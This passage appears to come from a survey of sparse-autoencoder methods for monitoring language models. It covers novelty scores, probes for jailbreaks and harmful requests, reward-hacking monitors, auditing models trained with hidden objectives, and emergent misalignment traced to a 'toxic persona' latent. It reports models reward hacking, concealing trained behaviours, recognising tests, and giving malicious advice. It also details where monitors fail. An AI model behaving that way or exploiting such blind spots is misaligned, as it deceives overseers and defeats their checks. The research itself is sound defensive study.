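Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, report a larger advantage for latents. They aim to keep a chatbot on its intended subject, such as business news, using only on-topic texts as the trusted set. At each layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they averaged each latent's activation over the text, left out latents that fire on almost everything, and kept the ten most active.

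They then counted how often latent i in one layer appeared together with latent j in the next. If C(i, j) is that count and N(i) is the total of C(i, j) over all j, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α)/(N(i) + αD),

where D is the size of the dictionary and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A text gets a high novelty score if its pairs of latents have low probability on average.

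The comparison method is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the language model is trained further on the trusted subject. The table shows AUROC.

| Trusted texts and anomalies | Latent transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, one subject against three others | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| ROSTD (requests to an assistant) | 0.953 | 0.973 |
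| CLINC150 (requests of 150 types) | 0.739 | 0.866 |
| Newsgroup posts against film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |

Latent transitions performed clearly better on AG News but worse on the other tests. For CLINC150, Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the latents are too coarse to separate such specific types of request. A trusted set with 150 types of request also contains so many combinations of latents that few new ones look unusual. The larger Gemma 2 9B did better on CLINC150 (0.836) but worse on AG News (about 0.85).

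A simpler version of the method checked only whether single latents, or pairs of latents in neighbouring layers, had appeared in the trusted texts. AUROC rose from 0.845 with single latents to 0.916 with pairs. Extending the sequences to three layers did not improve it further.

The comparison with raw activations is much weaker evidence. Shaheen and Mendelson replaced the latents with the 32 largest coordinates of each raw activation vector, and AUROC on AG News fell from 0.912 to 0.753 with the same type of sequence model. But a raw vector's information is spread over many coordinates, so a list of the largest ones summarizes it poorly. Massive activations can also take up places on the list regardless of the text's content. The test shows that a short list of latents works much better than a short list of coordinates, but it doesn't show whether latents beat a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour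 distance that uses the whole vector.

The readable labels did help explain some of the mistakes. When business news was the trusted subject, the technology articles that looked most familiar were mostly about company finances, such as a report on Intel's profits. Many of these "errors" therefore reflect overlapping categories. But the labels were not always sensible, and those for an article about Microsoft's instant-messaging software included "electron interactions and superconductivity". The listed transitions were also the least probable in each article, so they do little to explain why the overall score was low.

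### Does reconstruction error reveal novelty?

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined reconstruction error with a measure of surprising latents:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + sum over i of zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. The logarithm is 4.6 for a latent that is active on 1% of examples, 0 for one active on half, and negative for more common ones. They avoided top-k SAEs because fixing the number of active latents would hide any increase.

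Their cleanest experiment used a small version of GPT-2, trained from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes. Typos were therefore almost certainly new to it, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on the internet. The model read one character at a time, so typos didn't change how the text was divided into tokens. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents than clean ones. With typos in half the words, the average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the score would not reliably identify a single lightly misspelled story.

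For those lightly misspelled stories, the score's correlation with Mahalanobis distance was between -0.09 and 0.09. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.99 on the Alice and Bob tasks, because Johnston and colleagues correlated how well two detectors did across tasks, whereas Suresh and colleagues correlated the scores of individual texts. Two detectors can be equally accurate on every task and still rank different inputs within a task as the strangest.

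Low correlation could also mean that one of the scores is mostly noise, so Suresh and colleagues tested whether theirs was useful. They trained the model further on misspelled stories, grouped by score. Training on stories in the top 30% led to a final loss on new misspelled text over 3% lower than training on stories in the bottom 10%. Selecting stories by this score also worked better than selecting them by Mahalanobis distance. The score evidently captures something about what the model has yet to learn, but choosing good training examples is a different task from detecting novel inputs. The score is also the sum of two terms, so we can't attribute the result to reconstruction error alone.

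Other monitors use reconstruction error without sparse codes. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder only on safe inputs, so that it learns how safety-related signals in different layers normally vary together. A high reconstruction error indicates a possible attack. A typical SAE for a language model, by contrast, learns from broad text and may reconstruct unusual requests well.

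*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) used small SAEs to break down the evidence PatchCore uses to detect product defects. PatchCore compares patches of an image with stored patches. When it used the SAE's reconstruction and ignored the reconstruction error, it kept an average of 95.95% of its AUROC across 40 categories. That is a good result for a method meant to explain alarms, but the percentage understates the loss because guessing already scores 0.5. If the original AUROC were 0.98, it would fall to 0.94, a loss of about 8% of the detector's advantage over guessing. Scoring the discarded remainder, h − ĥ, by itself would test directly whether it contains the lost signal.

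## Do sparse-autoencoder features help to catch or discover particular behaviours?

The novelty scores in the previous section had to flag anything unfamiliar, but operators often want to detect something specific. For example, a company may want to stop users' phone numbers from reaching its chatbot, and it can collect or write messages that contain them. Engineers usually use labelled examples like these to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. But retraining a model may introduce an unwanted behaviour that nobody has identified, so the developer has no labelled examples of it.

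SAEs could help both to catch known behaviours and to discover new ones. A probe might need fewer training examples if its inputs were ready-made concepts instead of raw activations. Someone looking for a behaviour nobody has named could read through the SAE's feature labels as a list of candidates.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It used the last token's activation vector from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and built each SAE probe in three steps.

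1. Encode the training texts with the SAE.
2. For each latent, subtract its average activation on "no" texts from its average on "yes" texts, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences in either direction.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those latents into a probability.

The competing probes applied five standard methods to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

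Trying many probes can make the best one look better than it is. If ten probes are equally good and chance typically moves each one's measured AUROC by 0.01, the best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the raw-activation methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUROC.

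| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse; an SAE probe won the selection on 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | No meaningful gain |
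| Covariate shift | Eight tests with translated, altered or harder texts | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

One covariate-shift task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The researchers also had a language model rank latents by relevance and dropped the irrelevant ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

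An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probe beat the raw-activation probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when it used only the last token. But when the raw-activation probes also used the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

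#### An abstract concept

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that show whether a question is answerable. They trained probes on 2,000 questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. On new questions of the same type, the best single latents in Gemma 2 were about 80% accurate, and probes on raw activations were about 90% accurate.

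The sparse-autoencoder latents and the raw-activation probe both became erratic on other material. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which had an undefined variable. A few latents also did well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, but the probe did poorly. The selected latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

At an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good latents for three of the other tasks, but training on the original passages did not select them. An engineer would need labelled examples from the new setting to find those latents, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary probe.

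#### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their training data included jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a harmful text. The hardest test used prompts from other sources, two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

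A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A probe with only one SAE latent could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the missing signal was in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones than a probe trained on the original vectors.

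These results are encouraging for probes in general. Unlike a novelty score, a probe can learn from labels that a familiar-looking phishing request is harmful. The Anthropic distance score described earlier used no harmful examples and reached only about 0.85, although on different prompts.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objects that experiments like these do not test how well an SAE separates activations into concepts. He argues that even a perfect separation might not make small probes generalise much better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a short list of latents could not capture it. The objection is a reason to keep using SAEs to study models, but not to prefer them for monitoring when labelled examples exist.

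### Personal data in chat messages

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter ran each message through a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes classified every token from that model's activations. To protect customers' privacy, the engineers trained the probes on invented messages, but they had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

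The SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, and their advantage was largest on real messages. This held even against attention probes, which learn which tokens to take into account. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. The SAE also had a small dictionary of 32,768 latents, which may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. Language also mattered, since the SAE probes did not beat the raw-activation probes on English text alone.

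SAE probes were not clearly the best method. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, found as many items when the exact boundaries had to match, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire also reports that its SAE probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. The same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to do the task. This gap shows the value of reading activations, but it is weak evidence for SAEs in particular, because a raw-activation probe reads them too.

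### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that checks for signs of reward hacking while a model is still generating its answer.

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.
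2. They trained SAEs on activations from both copies, at each of the last four layers.
3. For each layer, they reduced the latents to a smaller set of principal components and trained a logistic regression to tell which copy had produced a token.
4. For a new response, they averaged the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and raised an alarm if the average was at least 0.5.

They tested the monitor on further copies trained on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a reward hack, and the table shows the monitor's F1 against those judgments.

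| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Every classifier in the experiment uses SAE latents, with no raw-activation baseline, so the results cannot show whether the SAE helped. Combining the latents into principal components also loses much of their readability, which is the other reason to use an SAE.

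The scores are hard to interpret even as evidence for activation monitoring. F1 depends on how common reward hacks are. If 82% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90. The training labels recorded which copy produced a response, not whether it was a hack. The classifier could therefore respond to any lasting difference between the copies, much as the detectors for Alice and Bob could respond to the names.

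The timing of the signal also varied between models. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the monitor's estimate for Llama started high and then fell, while its estimate for Qwen rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first few sentences would suit Llama better than Qwen.

### Searching for concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where someone has already specified the concept. Logistic regression or a well-written prompt is hard to beat on such tasks. They think SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts, because the dictionary provides a long but manageable list of precise candidates.

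Their main example is a study of news headlines by Rajiv Movva and colleagues. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors for the headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

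An unreliable latent does less damage when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a monitor. If a latent responds to only half of the headlines about protests, a monitor that relies on it will miss the rest, but the latent can still bring protests to a researcher's attention. The researcher can then label all the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This test can expose wrong suggestions, but it can't reveal concepts that were never suggested because the dictionary has no latent for them.

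Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense. The researcher has a question, such as what makes people read an article, but doesn't know the answer. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a model has to turn a vague worry into a comparison, usually between two models or two datasets. Such comparisons have produced surprises. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues found that people often preferred toxic replies when giving the kind of ratings used to train chatbots.

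#### Faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data by comparing SAE latents between harmful and harmless requests. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. They read the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the success of the near-perfect probe on raw activations.

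Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar faults and checked whether simpler tools could have found them. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers made the same discovery with a logistic regression on raw activations, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

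The second dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not. A latent that responds to bad grammar differed from many of the labels, and the sentences where they differed often looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling problem, but the latent matched the vote more often than the regression did on the mislabelled sentences.

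In both cases the researchers tried the simpler tool after the SAE had shown them what to look for, so the tests show that an ordinary probe contains the evidence, but not that people would have noticed it as quickly without the SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have found the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they happened to read the data by hand.

### Persona latents

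Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explained this behaviour by comparing latents before and after the fine-tuning. The table shows how they narrowed the list of latents.

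| Step | Latents remaining | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Train an SAE on GPT-4o's middle layer | 2.1 million | The layer and the training text |
| Rank latents by how much their average activation rose | 1,000 | 44 prompts likely to draw out the behaviour |
| Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and grade the replies | 10 | A definition of misalignment and instructions for an automated grader |
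| Read the texts that activate each latent most | 10, with labels | The researchers' own reading, helped by labels from another model |

The strongest latent responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others concern sarcasm. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. These interventions show that the direction can affect the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

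The latent could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the usual test found no misaligned answers until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Its activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but showed no misalignment on the same test.

Most of this procedure depended on already knowing the behaviour. To test whether latents could be found without that knowledge, Wang and colleagues ranked them on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 labels in an afternoon, and "toxic persona" might well alarm them. But testing each latent's effect still requires a behaviour to grade, and the researchers don't know how to do it without one. They also point out that the fine-tuning was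 brief and narrow, which made the change unusually easy to spot.

The persona explanation could also have been reached without an SAE, by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers trained a reasoning model to give bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, though GPT-4o writes no such reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but they report no measurements of the difference.

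Researchers who rely on labels can also find what they expect to find. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same comparison to several subjects and takes the 200 latents that rose most in each. The researchers then chose among these by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, deception and mockery. This is sensible for studying a known problem, but in an open-ended search it would miss a harmful change with a dull or misleading label.

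A large dictionary also takes too long to read in full. At one minute per latent, OpenAI's 2.1 million latents would take 35,000 hours. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a browsing tool that groups latents with similar labels and lets people zoom in on rare ones. The paper demonstrates the tool on 36,864 latents and finds clusters for punctuation and keyboard shortcuts, but does not test whether the tool helps anyone find a harmful behaviour.

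### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

A fair test of discovery is to hide a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran this test on a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but because the successful teams could combine methods, it doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

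Developers also use latents to examine models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares latents from different stages of training. Some of the latents that grew most were related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. Suppressing such latents made misaligned behaviour more common in some tests. The model sometimes said it suspected a test, so people could have noticed this tendency from its replies alone, but not how much it affected the results.

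Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much each tool helps to uncover hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

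| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to SAE latents gave little benefit on any type of model. The three most successful tools had a second language model write a wide range of prompts, and none used the internals of the model under investigation.

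The result counts against one way of using SAEs more than against SAEs in general. The tool listed the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, except where a language model had judged that the latents had no common theme. It did not rank latents by how much they had changed since the original Llama model, the kind of comparison that led OpenAI to the persona latents. A loyalty that appears only in conversations about geopolitics might be undetectable on generic prompts. The agent also limited performance, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to turn it into a correct guess.

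## Are the learned features stable and complete enough to define what is normal?

An SAE novelty score can count the latents that fire on an input but never fired on the trusted set. This works well only if a second training run would produce much the same latents, each latent fires whenever its concept is present, and the dictionary includes the rare concepts that matter most.

### Do the same latents appear in every training run?

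SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and changed only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

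Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another run responded to fragments of words. An operator would therefore find that concept in one dictionary but perhaps not in the other. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more latents active at once, and higher for an older design that penalises large activations.

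In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match for each latent. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the SAE's reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

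That is reassuring for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but less so for detecting novelty, because a novelty monitor relies on latents that seldom fire, which are the least likely to recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from one run, taken together, span much the same directions as those from another. Each run divides the same region of activation space differently, which can change which inputs a monitor flags. Suppose, for example, that activation vectors lie on a circle, and an SAE reconstructs each one from the two latents on either side of it. One run places its latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest latents in the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the runs share none, yet both cover the circle equally well. Suppose also that all the trusted vectors lie between 10° and 50°.

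| Input | Active latents, first run | Active latents, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, 10° to 50° | 0° and 120° | 300° and 60° |
| New, at 90° | 0° and 120° (no alarm) | 60° and 180° (alarm, 180° is new) |
| New, at −30° | 240° and 0° (alarm, 240° is new) | 300° and 60° (no alarm) |

Both new inputs are 40° outside the trusted range, but each dictionary flags only one of them. Using a distance computed from the reconstructed vectors would give both inputs the same result in each run, but would lose the readable list of latents.

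To make a more stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But selecting for recurrence tends to discard rarely active latents, some of which a novelty monitor might need. Further training also made some of the selected latents less stable, which suggests that the discarded directions had helped with reconstruction.

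### Massive activations and the most important latents

In several models where massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less likely to recur in another run than randomly chosen ones. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicted text when they set that latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

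Different training runs can learn different latents because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the part of the vector along this direction is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it, with activations of about 8.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions have zero error, and a top-k SAE limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so a run can learn either one.

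Such latents seem important because, as in the example, removing one of the pair leaves (5, −6.7), which adds a large error in a coordinate that should be zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. The latents mattered mainly because they cancelled one another's errors, not because each represented something the model needed.

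These latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but on tokens with massive activations they took about 63 of the 64 available places in the codes for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A monitor that reads the code at such a token therefore gets little information about the text.

Massive activations also distort the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.89% lay along the dominant direction, which the SAEs reproduced almost perfectly. They missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which is only 0.04% of the total. Similarly, an SAE for DINOv2-base, an image network, missed 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

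Delisle and Tan's correction has three steps.

1. Find the direction of greatest variance in the training activations.
2. Remove each activation vector's component along that direction, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. Add the removed component back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 33.9%. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from an existing SAE's importance ranking gave similar recurrence without retraining.

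A penalty on large activations also works. In the two-coordinate example, the total activation is 10 with the single latent and 16.7 with the pair, so the penalty favours the single latent. Adding the penalty to GPT-2's SAE raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Removing the dominant direction does not make the whole dictionary stable, because only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred afterward. The correction mainly helps an engineer who monitors a few important latents, and helps much less if the engineer counts every latent that has never fired before.

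### Do latents match real features?

A latent could recur in every run and still not correspond to a concept the model uses. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. To imitate real activations, they made some directions appear thousands of times as often as others. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

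All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, and another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. These percentages may not apply to language models, because real concepts are related to one another in ways that random directions are not.

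Korznikov and colleagues used a real model, Gemma 2 2B, to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose dictionaries were partly random. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's. A third let the decoder's directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table gives their summary of the results.

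| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict when latents fire | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to what the model outputs | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A partly random dictionary can still reflect a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in a new, learned direction. The close scores show that these tests barely distinguish a well-learned dictionary from a poor one, but they don't show that ordinary latents are meaningless.

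A monitor can work even if its features don't match the concepts the model uses, since any fixed set of directions will respond to some changes in the activations. Its explanations are harder to trust, though. If an alarm is attributed to a latent labelled "requests for passwords", a good score for that label doesn't establish that the model uses that concept.

### Do latents fire whenever their concept is present?

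A latent's label comes from passages that activate it, so the label doesn't show which similar passages the latent misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten more like them. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

They applied this to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with highly accurate labels, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared 62 new passages on which the latents had not fired with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

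Most of the latents tested were reliable, but those in larger SAEs were less so. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. For example, a "maths" latent may not fire on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" latent fires instead. Larger SAEs have more room for specific latents, so adding latents to cover more concepts may make the general ones less reliable.

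Low sensitivity can cause both missed anomalies and false alarms. If a latent for a dangerous concept doesn't fire, it can't help detect that concept. For a false alarm, suppose a latent fires on 20% of the passages that contain its concept, and the trusted set contains five such passages. If the latent fires independently on each passage, the chance that it fires on none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%. In that case, the monitor would wrongly treat the concept as new the next time the latent fired. For a latent with a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

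These averages probably overstate how well the dictionaries would work for novelty detection. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens. They also excluded many that stopped firing when they shortened the text around an example. Together, these exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the SAEs with a million latents. The results therefore provide little evidence about latents for rare concepts.

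### Rare concepts

An SAE is trained to reduce its average reconstruction error, and a latent for a rare concept reduces that error very little. Suppose two concepts change the activation vector by the same amount, but one appears once in every thousand tokens and the other once in every million. A latent for the common concept reduces the average error a thousand times as much. With a limited number of latents, training will usually produce one for the common concept rather than the rare one, even if the rare one is an attempt to sabotage a safety test.

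On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, all four types of SAE recovered almost only the most common directions. The rarest concepts may also be missing from the SAE's training text, as may any behaviour the model acquires later, during fine-tuning.

An anomaly with no matching latent may still be detectable, because it may raise the reconstruction error. But that error is already substantial for ordinary text. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs failed to reconstruct 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so a small extra error from one rare concept may not stand out.

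One possible remedy is to train a specialised SAE on text chosen to make a rare concept more common. If the concept appears once in a thousand tokens instead of once in a million, training favours giving it a latent much more strongly. This may only partly work, as it did when Smith and colleagues trained an SAE further on conversations.

Specialisation also requires someone to choose the subject, and an SAE trained on biology may still have no latent for deception. A specialised SAE makes most sense when people know the general subject but not the specific danger, and so can't train a probe for it. For example, a company worried about biological weapons could train an SAE on a wide range of biology texts and look for latents that routine questions never activate.

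### Single neurons as an alternative

Some researchers now argue that monitors and other tools could read the network's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. In a language model, a neuron is a unit in one of the feedforward blocks, which alternate with the attention heads. It computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's running activation vector. Reading neurons requires no separate training run, so the results don't depend on the seed chosen for an SAE. There is also no reconstruction error, although a monitor that reads only neurons misses what the attention heads contribute directly.

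Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this impression came largely from poor tools and flaws in older networks. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

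*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. Telling passages that activate a neuron from similar ones that do not is harder and more relevant to a monitor.

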